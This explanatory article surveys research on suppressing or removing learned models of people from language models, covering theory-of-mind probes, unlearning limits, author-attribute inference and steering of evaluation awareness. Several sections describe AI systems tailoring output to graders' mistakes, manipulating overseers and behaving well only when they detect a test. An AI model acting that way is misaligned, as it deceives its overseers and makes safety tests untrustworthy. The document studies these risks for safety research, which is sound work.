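# Removing or suppressing learned models of people in trained neural networks

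## What a network's model of people is, and why one might remove it

A *human model* is whatever inside a neural network lets it predict what people believe, want, approve or do. Developers train large language models, which are neural networks, to predict text. People wrote most of that text, and much of it concerns what people believe, want and do, so a network that predicts it well has to pick up regularities about people. Michal Kosinski, a researcher at Stanford, makes a strong version of this claim in PsyPost's *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability* (2025): human language reflects reasoning, personality and emotion, so predicting the next word means modelling those processes too. Developers then usually train the network further on human ratings of its answers, which can teach it what raters approve of. Some AI safety researchers would like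 to remove the human model from a trained network, or at least keep it from affecting the network's output.

### How a network holds what it has learned

A neural network is a long calculation. Text goes in as numbers, the numbers pass through a stack of stages called *layers*, and the last layer gives a probability for each possible next word. The *weights*, or parameters, are the stored numbers that the layers multiply by. A large model has billions of them, and they stay the same from one input to the next. The *activations* are the numbers that the network computes for one particular input. During training, a program compares each prediction with the word that came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more likely. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a network that already works, on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

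Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, warn that deleting information from a model is unlike deleting a record from a database, because nobody can cleanly locate a given piece of information among the parameters. Researchers can, however, look for information in the activations by training a *probe*, a small classifier that uses them to predict some property, such as whether a sentence is about the past. If the probe classifies new sentences correctly, the activations contain that information in a form the probe can use. If it fails, a more flexible probe might still succeed. Even a successful probe does not show that the network uses the information. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

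### Four kinds of human model

The term "human models" comes from Kumar and Garrabrant (2019). *Thoughts on Human Models* distinguishes what people want on reflection from the procedures they use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approval or what looks good in the time available. It uses "human models" for models that capture these judging procedures, such as an accurate machine-learned predictor of whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. The term also covers models of other aspects of human thought and behaviour, even those not built to capture preferences.

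One label was enough for Kumar and Garrabrant, who were writing about designs for future systems. Somebody editing an existing network needs finer distinctions, because the label covers at least four different things there.

The most general is *theory of mind*, the ability to infer what another person believes and intends, including when the belief is false. Psychologists test for it with the *false-belief task*. In one version, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag and cannot see into it, reads the label. The person taking the test must say what Sam believes is in the bag. The right answer is chocolate, and getting it requires distinguishing what Sam believes from what the bag contains.

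Kosinski gave this story to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. It assigned a 99% probability to "chocolate" as the end of a sentence about what Sam believes, and 100% to "popcorn" for what she sees on opening the bag. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) then changed the details. The model still assigned a 95% probability to Sam believing the bag held chocolate when the bag was transparent, 98% when she could not read, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a model's average score. Similarly, a pupil who gets 5 × 5 right but 213 × 261 wrong has probably memorised a times table rather than learned to multiply.

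Kosinski (2024), in *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, used a harder test of 40 newly written tasks. Each had a false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. To solve a task, a model had to get all eight right. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children. The true-belief stories only partly answer Ullman's objection. A model that always answers with the label fails them, but a table in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) shows that OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, got every false-belief item right on one paraphrased test and only 36% of the true-belief items. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still describes the performance of frontier models as brittle, though it reports that they match people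 on many of the tests.

Removal depends less on whether any of this deserves the name "theory of mind" than on whether the network contains something that can be found and changed, and it seems to. The same survey describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers gave false-belief stories to two fairly small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, and trained probes on their attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. The probes could separately detect what the character believed and what the reader knew to be true. Pushing the activations along the directions the probes had found changed the models' performance on theory-of-mind tasks, including tasks not used to train the probes.

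A *user model* is much narrower. It is a network's internal estimate of the person it is talking to, such as their age, education or opinions. An *evaluator model* is what a network has learned about the people or programs that grade or test it, such as which answers a rater rates highly or what an automatic test checks. *Evaluation awareness*, a network's internal or stated recognition that somebody is testing it, draws on this model. The remaining kind is knowledge of particular people and of human psychology, such as the dates of a novelist's life or the fact that people in a hurry skip the small print. These kinds overlap, but a network could presumably lose one and keep another, for example by losing everything it learned from psychology textbooks while still flattering its user.

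### The case for removal

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine engineers asking an AI system to design mass transit for a new city. The engineers first run it on made-up city data. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and supporting arguments. The engineers must then decide whether to go ahead with the real city.

The engineers can only check whether a design looks good to them. Kumar and Garrabrant think the strength of that evidence depends a good deal on whether the system models people. If the system used only knowledge of transit, a design that looks good is decent evidence of a design that is good. If it also used knowledge of what engineers approve, the design may look good because of that knowledge, and the evidence is weaker. Suppose, for illustration, that one candidate design in ten is good, and that good designs always look good. If one bad design in twenty also looks good,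 then a design that passes inspection is good with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 69%. If a model of the inspectors lets half the bad designs look good, the probability drops to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18%, even though the inspectors have done the same work. This is the independent-audit argument, which holds that judges' approval is better evidence when a system's output depends less on knowledge of them.

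Kumar and Garrabrant point out a gap in their own argument. Engineers who reject a bad design will adjust the system and try again, and over many rounds this selects for designs that get past them, whether or not the system models people. They think this pressure is weaker because it acts once per round of debugging, whereas a system with a human model can adapt to its judges every time it runs. That seems right, though nobody has measured the difference.

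The second argument is about manipulation. It is much easier to deceive people, or to hide an activity from them, if you know what they will overlook and how they will respond. Kumar and Garrabrant worry that a bug or a slightly wrong objective could be enough to make a system that models people accurately use that model against them. Garrabrant later based his case mainly on oversight. He thinks an overseer might learn to tell whether a network is reasoning about physics or about people, but has little hope that anyone could tell whether it is reasoning about people for good purposes or bad ones.

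In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, describes a related problem in training an AI to be honest. He imagines training an AI both to do a task, such as making money, and to answer questions about the world. The training questions are ones that people can reliably answer. The hope is that the AI learns what he calls the *intended policy*, which is to report whatever it knows, including any information it uses in doing the task. But it would score just as well by predicting how a human would answer. This is one form of the *instrumental policy*, which is to answer well only because good answers score well in training. The two policies differ on questions that no human could have answered. Suppose the AI bought a stock because it inferred a coming merger from signs that everyone else missed. Under the intended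 policy it would report the merger, whereas if it were predicting a human's answer it would give the explanation a human would have come up with.

Christiano gives two reasons to fear the second outcome. First, if the human answers contain predictable errors, a network scores better by reproducing them than by answering honestly. Second, a network that already predicts people can reuse that machinery to answer questions, whereas answering honestly may need new machinery for putting its own information into words. The second reason makes the network's model of people a natural target for removal.

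Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since formalized the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their version of the instrumental policy is the *evaluation simulator*, an AI that answers with whatever its evaluator would believe. For example, a network might be trained on an engineer's labels to classify code as correct or incorrect. Even if every label is right, the network could learn to predict either correctness or the engineer's judgment, and these differ only on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to find. The paper proves that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every agent that is optimal for the training objective under all conditions is an evaluation simulator. It also proves that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does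 not favor any one of several equally capable agents may still produce an evaluation simulator.

The second theorem establishes only a possibility, not how often it occurs. It also doesn't rule out methods that act on the network's internals, since these may distinguish between agents that behave alike in training. The first theorem implies that where the evaluator's errors help determine the score, a network without a model of the evaluator will score worse in training. Christiano has opposed hiding information about people as the remedy.

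### The case for keeping human models

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged that it is hard to say what a good transit system is without modelling the people who will ride on it, and that even an abstract puzzle contains information about whoever set it. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, and others who share his view object to the whole idea on these grounds. They argue that users want very few of the things a system could do, and that identifying those few takes a great deal of information about what users want. A system that holds this information has a human model. Removing the model makes the system less useful, and developers will choose a more useful one unless something stops them all at once.

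Oversight raises the same problem, because people who give feedback on how a system reasons, and not just on its results, also teach it about themselves. Withholding that feedback to keep the system from learning about them could easily do safety more harm than good. Garrabrant grants that the risks on the two sides differ in kind and wants researchers to work on both. Shah grants that a system for physics needs less knowledge of people than a system for marketing.

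The objection looks close to decisive against removing theory of mind from a general assistant, but it is much weaker against narrow targets. Few useful tasks require a network to recognise that it is being tested, or to estimate a patient's politics before answering a medical question. The audit argument also mostly concerns a narrow target, the network's model of its evaluators. However, if that model is removed but theory of mind is left intact, the network might work out again what its evaluators want.

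### Suppression and removal

Kumar and Garrabrant mostly had in mind systems that would never acquire a human model. That is no longer possible for a network already trained on human text, so later proposals, such as one from 2021 to delete human models from the weights, start from the trained network. They can achieve *suppression*, where the knowledge stays in the network but does not show in its behaviour. The stronger result is *removal*, where the network is no better able to use or regain the knowledge than one that never learned it.

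Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, give the stricter idea an exact form. Let $D$ be the training data and $F$ the part whose influence should go. Retrain from scratch on everything in $D$ except $F$ and call the result $\Theta_R$, the reference model. An edited network $\Theta'$ has approximately unlearned $F$ if

$$\mathrm{Dist}(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)) \le \tau,$$

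where $\mathcal{L}$ is the distribution of networks that the procedure yields (training involves chance), Dist is some agreed measure of distance and $\tau$ is a tolerance. They want to keep the word "unlearning" for this. Most of the field uses it for any further training meant to make a network lose specified knowledge or abilities, and often judges success by whether the network stops giving the right answers. That can mislead in a surprising way. A network that never saw the material would still guess some of the answers, so a network that gets none of them right has probably learned to refuse.

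The definition does not fit models of people well. Bogen and colleagues point out that retraining removes documents and cannot target patterns that a network has learned across many of them. It might be possible to come close to listing the documents that contain a novelist's biography, but theory of mind is spread over nearly everything that people have written.

Many methods deliberately aim for suppression rather than removal. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls suppression the more pragmatic choice, because true removal often means changing all the parameters and may make the network less useful. But the two can be hard to tell apart from a network's outputs. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, show this in a toy network that compresses sixteen features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. They trained the output to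 stop reporting one feature. Afterwards, the output ranked inputs with the feature above inputs without it 50.5% of the time, which is about chance. When they reset one constant, added just before the output, to its old value, the figure rose to 81.5%. Recovery was only partial, since with false positives held to about 1%, the restored output detected the feature in 35.5% of the inputs that had it. When they also let the earlier weights change during suppression, resetting the constant no longer helped and a simple probe fell to near chance, but more flexible probes still found traces of the feature.

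Something similar happens in larger networks. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) covers twelve unlearning methods for image classifiers. For most of them, strengthening the right internal features brought back the supposedly deleted classes at high rates. Neither experiment involved models of people, but they establish that a network's failure to output something is poor evidence that it has been removed, and there is no obvious reason for knowledge of people to be an exception.

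Whether suppression is enough depends on who is relying on the result. A company that runs a network on its own servers and doesn't want it to act on a guess about the user's age may be content with suppression for as long as it holds. Suppression is much less suitable for anyone who releases the weights, since a stranger can fine-tune them, or who plans to train the network further. It is also a poor fit for the audit argument. An engineer reading the transit design wants to know that it wasn't tailored to win her approval. If the network still contains the evaluator model, she has to trust that the suppression held on this particular input. She can't check that by reading the design, because a design tailored to win her approval would look fine too.

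## Specifying which knowledge of people should go

To suppress or remove a network's knowledge of people, somebody has to specify that knowledge with examples, because a training program cannot act on an instruction such as "forget about people". The *forget set* holds examples of what should go, and the *retain set* holds examples on which performance should stay the same. A separate *test set*, which the editing method never uses, shows whether the change extends beyond the examples used to make it.

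The four kinds of human model need different examples and different criteria for success. Evaluation awareness has its own row below because a network could lose the ability to detect a test and still be able to predict what graders like.

| Human model | What should go | Forget set | Retain set | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | Working out what somebody believes when the facts are otherwise | Stories in which a character misses a change | The same stories, with questions about where things really are | In unfamiliar kinds of story, answers follow the facts and ignore what the character saw |
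| User model | Estimating a user's age, education or opinions from indirect clues | Messages with such clues, paired with questions about the writer | Questions about the clues themselves, such as where a dialect word comes from | Changing the clues does not change the answer to an unrelated question |
| Evaluator model | Predicting what a grader will approve | Answers that the grader overrates or underrates | Answers that the grader judges correctly | Output no longer leans towards the grader's known mistakes |
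| Evaluation awareness | Telling a test from ordinary use | Test prompts and real requests that differ in little else | The underlying tasks, in both settings | Behaviour is the same in both settings, and probes cannot tell them apart |
| Knowledge of particular people and of psychology | A stated body of facts | Questions about one novelist's life | Questions about her contemporaries | The network does no better than one that never saw the material |

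Only the last row resembles ordinary unlearning, which removes a body of facts. The other rows involve removing an inference, and the network should often keep the facts behind it.

### Guessing who wrote a text

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) measured how well language models guess personal attributes from what people write. In one example, a Reddit user complained about an intersection on the way to work where they always got stuck waiting for a hook turn. GPT-4 inferred that the user came from Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. The researchers collected 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and labelled them by hand for age, education, sex, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income, which took about 112 hours and produced 1,184 labels. Nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, then guessed the same attributes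 from the comments alone.

The models' first guess was right about 85% of the time, and at least one of three guesses was right about 95% of the time. Using the models cost roughly 1/100 as much as using people and took 1/240 of the time. Anonymising the comments first gave little protection. Good commercial tools removed the obvious personal details, but the models could still infer many attributes, including location and age, from cues such as regional slang.

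The researchers inferred the labels from the profiles, and no user confirmed them, so the figures measure agreement with a careful human reader. The labellers had the advantage of seeing which forum each comment came from, and they could use a search engine for the hardest cases. Models have improved a lot since 2023, so newer ones can probably do at least as well, unless their developers have trained them to refuse.

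The Melbourne guess relies on knowledge about traffic. A forget set of such facts would damage the network's knowledge of geography, and the network could still guess from every other clue. To remove this ability, the forget set should instead contain examples of the step from the clue to the writer, and the retain set should ask directly where drivers make hook turns. The developer also has to decide how the network should treat information that users volunteer, because it would be less useful if it ignored a user's statement that she is twelve.

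### How one network tracks beliefs

Researchers can find a network's model of people by asking the network questions or by training probes, which can read user attributes and evaluation awareness from activations. Neither method reveals how the network gets from a story to an answer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira et al., 2025) traced this process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer open-weight model from Meta. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains.

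The network reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer updates the activations for every token. The answer emerges in steps:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the activations for the characters and containers carry a marker of order, which the researchers call an *ordering ID*. Bob is "first character" and Carla is "second character", whatever their names.
2. In layers 33 to 38, copies of these markers sit with the drinks. The activations for "coffee" now amount to "second character, second container, second drink".
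3. The question names Carla and the cup, and by layer 34 copies of their markers have reached the last token of the prompt. Attention heads match these copies against the markers stored with each drink. What they bring back is only the marker "second drink".
4. The last token holds that marker through layer 52. Between layers 52 and 56, the network uses it to fetch the word itself, and the answer is "coffee".

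Prakash and colleagues call this kind of lookup a *lookback*. The network puts a label beside a piece of information early on, keeps a copy of the label elsewhere, and uses the copy to find the information when a question requires it. If the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, the network performs another lookback. The activations for that sentence carry a marker of who can see whom. The lookup happens between layers 24 and 31, and the network then answers questions about Bob as if he knew about the cup. The researchers suspect that this step fetches Carla's marker, but they have not confirmed it.

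The evidence comes from copying activations between stories. In one experiment, the second story reverses the order and changes the drinks, so that Carla fills the cup first, with tea. The researchers copied the activations at the last token from this run into the run on the original story. If those activations held the word "tea", the output should change from "coffee" to "tea". If they held only "first drink", it should change to "beer", which is the right answer in neither story. Copying from layers 34 to 52 consistently gave "beer". Copying from layers after 56 gave "tea" in all 80 cases. The same mechanism appeared in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and in the much smaller Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

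The stories are easy, though, because the prompt spells out the rules of belief, including that characters know only about actions they perform or observe. Characters who missed something have no belief about it, rather than a false one. When the stories had three characters instead of two, none of the three networks could consistently solve those that specified who could see whom.

One possible target for removal is the part of the activations that carries the markers, which can be small. In an earlier preprint, Prakash and colleagues identified a 14-dimensional part for the markers stored with the drinks and a 167-dimensional part for those on the characters and containers. They also repeated some of the experiments on BigToM, an existing collection of stories that includes false beliefs, and found similar steps at similar layers but in significantly different parts of the activations.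 They call this evidence preliminary, but if it holds up, an edit fitted to the restaurant stories could leave belief tracking in other stories untouched.

The other drawback is that most of this machinery is not specific to modeling minds. The network presumably uses much the same markers to answer what is in Carla's cup as to answer what Carla believes is in it. Disabling them would probably make the network lose track of who has what. The lookup of who can see whom is more specific to belief, so it looks like a better candidate for disabling.

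### A forget set of false-belief stories

Suppose a developer wants to remove theory of mind and writes 2,000 false-belief stories as the forget set. In each story, one person puts an object somewhere and leaves, and another person moves it. The question is where the first person will look for it.

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes a case in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A network can predict that Anne will look in the kitchen simply because forks are usually in kitchens. So before any editing begins, the stories should be written so that the object starts in the unlikely place in half of them.

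The retain set should differ from the forget set as little as possible. For example, the developer can keep the same story but ask where the fork is now, which requires following the plot but not thinking about Anne. In another version, Anne stays and watches. Such matched versions are hard to make from existing tests. Prakash and colleagues mention a BigToM story in which opening a gate releases a flood. If the story is edited so that the gate stays shut, the text still describes the flood and no longer makes sense. They wrote their own stories from four templates, with lists of 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 states, so that they could change one element at a time.

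Researchers can produce matched examples quickly with templates, but they can easily mistake a new name for a new situation. If the test set comes from the same template as the forget set, a good result shows only that the edit covers that template. The test set needs stories of another form, such as one with a mislabelled tin or one where a character mishears an address, as well as tasks that are not stories.

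A network that cannot separate Anne's view from the facts would probably answer that she will look where the fork really is. It would get almost every false-belief question wrong and almost every question right in the version where Anne watches. A false-belief score near zero is therefore roughly what one would expect from real removal, though such a score would be suspicious on factual questions. Scores near half would suggest guessing, and refusals would suggest suppression.

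Suppose all of this works, and the edited network also fails on false-belief stories of new kinds. It may still be able to do the following:

- It may recognise irony. When somebody says "lovely weather" in a downpour, the network has to infer that the speaker doesn't mean it, but nobody in the scene has a false belief.
- It may persuade. Selling insurance to a nervous first-time buyer depends on knowing what the buyer is afraid of, and the buyer may be right about all the facts.
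- It may guess a reader's education from the vocabulary and spelling of a question, much as the networks tested by Staab and colleagues guessed it from Reddit comments.
- It may predict a grader. If raters have rewarded long, confident answers, the network can go on producing them without representing anyone's beliefs.

The last of these matters most for the audit argument, because the developer could report that theory of mind is gone while the network still tailors its transit designs to the engineers.

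### What a lower score means

Even for false beliefs alone, a lower score may not show that the developer has removed what they meant to remove. Hu and colleagues note that saying a network has theory of mind can mean either that it gives the answers people give or that it also reaches them by the same computation. They draw an analogy with the mirror test, which an animal passes by touching a mark on its own forehead after seeing its reflection. An engineer could make a robot pass without recognising itself by programming it to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it senses a red dot.

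A high score before the edit may therefore have come partly from shortcuts. The edit might remove the shortcuts and leave a more general ability intact, or remove that ability while the shortcuts keep the score high. A failure can also have more than one cause. In the version of the popcorn story with a transparent bag, a network that hasn't learned what "transparent" implies will fail, however well it can infer what people think. Hu and colleagues note that people also do worse on such altered stories, though not as badly as networks. An edited network might fail a false-belief test because it can no longer follow a long story.

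Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tried to test for the computation itself. On their view, a theory of mind is a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour, so it should apply in every setting and work in both directions, from mental states to actions and back. They tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on an invented scenario in which a character named Jason stands next to a closed box and about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. They asked the model which container Jason would open under all 243 combinations of what he believed, what he liked and what the containers really held.

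GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with a rule-based model of human reasoning that includes beliefs, desires and the effort of walking. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the rule-based model chooses the box 85% of the time, but a rule that always chooses the box fitted GPT-4o's predictions less well.

Muchovej and colleagues then set the same problem at a film festival, replacing the box with a film starting in 5 minutes, the basket with one starting in 90 minutes, and the fruits with genres. A network with one general theory should treat the two worlds alike, but GPT-4o's predictions of actions in the first world correlated at only 0.48 with those in the second. When it inferred mental states from actions, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs, 0.18 for desires and 0.39 for both together.

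The last study looked for consistency within each world. If GPT-4o used a single causal model, then its inference about a mental state $m$, given an action $a$ and the other mental states $n$, should follow from its own predictions by Bayes's rule:

$$P(m \mid a, n) \propto P(a, n \mid m)\,P(m).$$

The researchers also ran a more lenient check, feeding each inferred mental state back to GPT-4o to see whether it would predict the action the state was supposed to explain. GPT-4o fell short of the near-perfect agreement they expected on both checks, in both worlds.

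They conclude that the model's predictions are unrelated to its inferences, which is a stronger claim than that. The two worlds are also not quite equivalent, because waiting an extra 85 minutes is a different kind of burden from walking 50 steps, and someone with a good theory of mind might weigh them differently. That could explain some of the mismatch in actions, but it explains the very weak match in desires less convincingly. The tests also date from November 2024 and covered one model, which many others have since surpassed, so they are better evidence about how to measure theory of mind than about what current networks can do.

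Beliefs carried over between the two worlds far better than desires did, which fits with the lookback mechanism that Prakash and colleagues found for tracking beliefs, though in other networks. Perhaps networks of this generation had mechanisms for tracking who knows what, repeated for different kinds of story, but no single theory connecting them to wants and actions. If so, an edit could not remove theory of mind as one thing and would have to deal with each mechanism separately.

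Training experiments have raised similar doubts about the tests. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025), reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for right answers, led networks with 7 billion parameters to write out sensible reasoning about who believed what. Networks with 3 billion or fewer also became accurate, but their written reasoning became short and much less meaningful. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples often worked just as well as reinforcement learning. These results suggest that a network can pass the tests without explicitly simulating mental states. The small networks may still have tracked beliefs without writing them out, since Llama-3-70B-Instruct went through all the steps described above before it produced a word.

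A network can also predict somebody's behaviour without using the prediction. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call accurate prediction *literal* theory of mind. They call it *functional* theory of mind when a network adapts its own behaviour to the other party, and they measure this by regret, the reward lost over $T$ rounds compared with the best possible play:

$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(r_t^{*} - r_t\right),$$

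where $r_t$ is the reward the network gets in round $t$ and $r_t^{*}$ is what the best play would get.

In one experiment, networks played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so random play scores about 1 point per round less than always winning. Llama-2 70B Chat predicted 92.1% of the opponent's moves but still scored 0.857 points per round less than always winning. If it had played the winning reply to its own predictions, it would have scored only 0.119 less. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained to reason at length, predicted only 63.7% of the moves but scored just 0.074 points per round less than always winning.

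Functional knowledge is the kind to measure for the audit argument. A network that can name an engineer's favourite design poses little risk if this doesn't affect its work, while one that can't name it might still tailor designs to her. Asking the network what its evaluators think would therefore be a poor test of whether its model of them is gone. A better test would be to change the evaluators and see whether the designs change.

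Riemer and colleagues think it makes no practical difference whether good predictions come from an explicit model of other minds, while Hu and colleagues want evaluations to target the computation that produces the behaviour. Which advice to follow depends on whether the goal is suppression or removal. Varied behavioural tests are enough to judge suppression, but judging removal also requires evidence from inside the network or from further training.

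### Whether anyone could finish the list

An early objection to the 2021 proposal to delete human models from a network's weights was that somebody would first need an exhaustive list of what the network must not know about people. Such a list looks impossible to write. The false-belief example left out irony, persuasion and graders, and a longer list would still miss something. Knowledge that doesn't seem to be about people, such as the traffic rules of Melbourne, can also help predict them. Testing has the same problem, since Hu and colleagues doubt that evaluations will ever cover every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible.

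A narrower target, such as knowledge of evaluators only, is easier to specify. Developers know which automatic tests they run, who their raters are and which guidelines the raters follow. They can also collect thousands of verdicts from the raters whose approval the network should not predict.

The forget set has to contain cases where the grader is wrong, because those are the only cases where predicting the grader differs from answering well. Developers can only supply the mistakes they know about. For example, an engineer who labels code and misses the subtlest bugs cannot write the forget set herself, because she would have to find a bug to include it as one she misses. A colleague could plant bugs and record which ones she misses, but this would sample her blind spots only for the kinds of bug the colleague thought to plant.

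The knowledge to be removed also has no clear boundary. That readers trust confident prose, for example, helps a model predict a human grader, but it is also true of readers in general. Knowledge of automatic graders is easier to specify, because developers can read exactly what the program checks, but knowing what such programs usually check is part of knowing how to write software.

A developer may not need to list every piece of knowledge about people that should go. The network learned to predict people by generalising from examples, and an edit might generalise too. If many uses of a human model depend on one mechanism, disabling that mechanism with a few examples would disable it for all of them. The evidence is mixed. The changes made to Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B in the 2024 experiment carried over to other theory-of-mind tasks, but Prakash and colleagues found that different parts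 of the activations were used for two collections of stories about belief. A developer who targets evaluators can at least measure how far an edit generalises by leaving one kind of grader out of the forget set, then checking whether the network still tailors its answers to that grader.

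## Steering a network away from recognising its evaluators

Researchers have direct results for one narrow target, evaluation awareness. Their experiments use *activation steering*, which strengthens or weakens a concept by adding a vector to the network's activations as it runs, without changing the weights.

Developers steer a network away from recognising its evaluators mainly to check their own tests. If a network behaves well only because it has recognised a test, the test makes it look safer than it is. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites this case from a 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model and its testing) by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

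### From pairs of prompts to a steering vector

A steering vector often comes from contrasting prompts. Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs that Hua and colleagues had written in 2025. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one has a phrase such as "You are talking to a real user:" where the other has "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". The researchers ran each network on all 32 prompts and recorded the activations at the last token. They took these from the *residual stream*, the running total that each layer reads from and adds its own result to. They then subtracted one set from the other and averaged:

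$$v_\ell = \frac{(r_1 - e_1) + (r_2 - e_2) + \dots + (r_{16} - e_{16})}{16},$$

where $r_1$ is the activations at layer $\ell$ for the real-user prompt in the first pair, $e_1$ is those for the evaluator prompt in the same pair, and so on. This is a *difference-of-means* vector.

Suppose the activations were only two numbers. A recipe request gives (4, 7) with the real-user phrase and (1, 3) with the evaluator phrase. A tax question gives (9, 2) and (6, −2). The difference is (3, 4) both times, even though the topics have little in common, so that is the vector. In a real network the differences vary from pair to pair, so the researchers average them.

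To steer, they rescale the vector to length 1, call the result $\hat{v}_\ell$, and add a multiple of it to $a_\ell$, the activations at layer $\ell$ for whatever the network is processing:

$$a_\ell' = a_\ell + \alpha\, m_\ell\, \hat{v}_\ell.$$

Here $m_\ell$ is the average length of the activations at that layer and $\alpha$ is the strength. In the example, $\hat{v}_\ell$ is (0.6, 0.8). If the average length is 10, a strength of −0.5 adds (−3, −4), which turns the activations for the real-user recipe request into those for the evaluator version. Positive strengths move the activations towards "real user".

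No theory gives the right layer or strength, so researchers try many. Heidari and colleagues did 3,374 steering runs, each at one layer and one strength, mostly with strengths between −1 and 1. If the strength is too low, steering has no visible effect. At a strength of 1, the added vector is as long as a typical activation, and the later layers receive inputs unlike those in training. The output can then become repetitive, garbled or empty. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B returned empty answers at some combinations of layer and strength, but the other three models the team steered did not.

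A steered network may still write fluently but become slightly worse at judging what it is doing. This is harder to notice than an empty answer, and it could have affected most of the results below.

### Evaluation awareness in open-weight models

Before steering, Heidari and colleagues tested whether the direction generalised to prompts not used to construct it. They used it as a probe on six open-weight models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Olmo3-7B, Olmo3-32B, Gemma4-31B and Nemotron3-49B. They scored each prompt by how far its activations lay along $\hat{v}_\ell$. The ordinary prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The test prompts came from MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to say something it has reason to think is false.

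The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen ordinary prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen test prompt. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. All six models exceeded 0.7 at their best layer, while random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer.

That signal is real but not strong, since it comes from the best of many layers and some layers did worse than chance. In Nemotron3-49B, only the earliest layers separated the two kinds of prompt at the last token. When the researchers averaged over all tokens, the middle layers separated them the wrong way round, with MASK prompts looking more like ordinary use than the real conversations did. The researchers think it unlikely that the direction tracks style or topic, because each pair of prompts holds these fixed. But the Nemotron result makes confidence about the other models hard to justify, since MASK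 prompts and casual chat differ in many ways besides one being a test.

The researchers next asked whether the models mention being tested. They sampled three answers to each of 1,000 MASK prompts and had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, score each answer from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model changes its answer because it believes somebody is testing it). The share of answers scoring above 0 ranged from 0.17% for Nemotron3-49B to 6.1% for Olmo3-32B.

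The probe score barely predicted which answers would state awareness of being tested. The rank correlation between the two, which can range from −1 to 1, stayed between −0.19 and 0.19 for every model and layer. In four of the six models, a random direction reached a higher peak correlation than the probe. Searching transcripts for phrases like "this is a test" therefore measures something different from what the probe measures.

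The measured rate of stated awareness also depends on how it is judged. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 a looser instruction and a scale from 0 to 100, it rated 57–67% of the answers from the further-trained Olmo models as showing some awareness, compared with 3–6% under the stricter instruction. The researchers read 80 answers on which the two scores disagreed most, and only four explicitly mentioned evaluation. Most of the others discussed the role assigned in the prompt, which the looser instruction allowed the judge to count as awareness.

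The researchers steered four of the models. Pushing towards "evaluation" raised the average score by up to about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. The effect in Qwen3-32B was irregular. A rise of 1.5 on a 3-point scale is large, but a vector made from prompts that mention an evaluator may simply make the network more likely to bring up evaluators as a topic. The researchers describe random-direction controls for the probe and the correlations, but not for steering.

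Steering towards "real user", which is the relevant test of suppression, did not reliably lower the score. The average score before steering was between 0.03 and 0.07, so it had almost no room to fall. The experiment shows that steering along the direction can make a network produce statements about being tested, but it does not show whether steering against it would stop a network that makes them often.

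Olmo's developers publish copies of the model from several stages of training, so the researchers could check when the direction arose. The base models, trained only to predict text, already separated test prompts from ordinary ones, and training on example answers sharpened the separation. The direction's cosine similarity between the base model and the later stages was 0.72 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 for the larger one, where 1 means an identical direction. Between the later stages it was at least 0.998. The response to steering grew with training in the smaller model, but in the larger one it was strongest in the base model.

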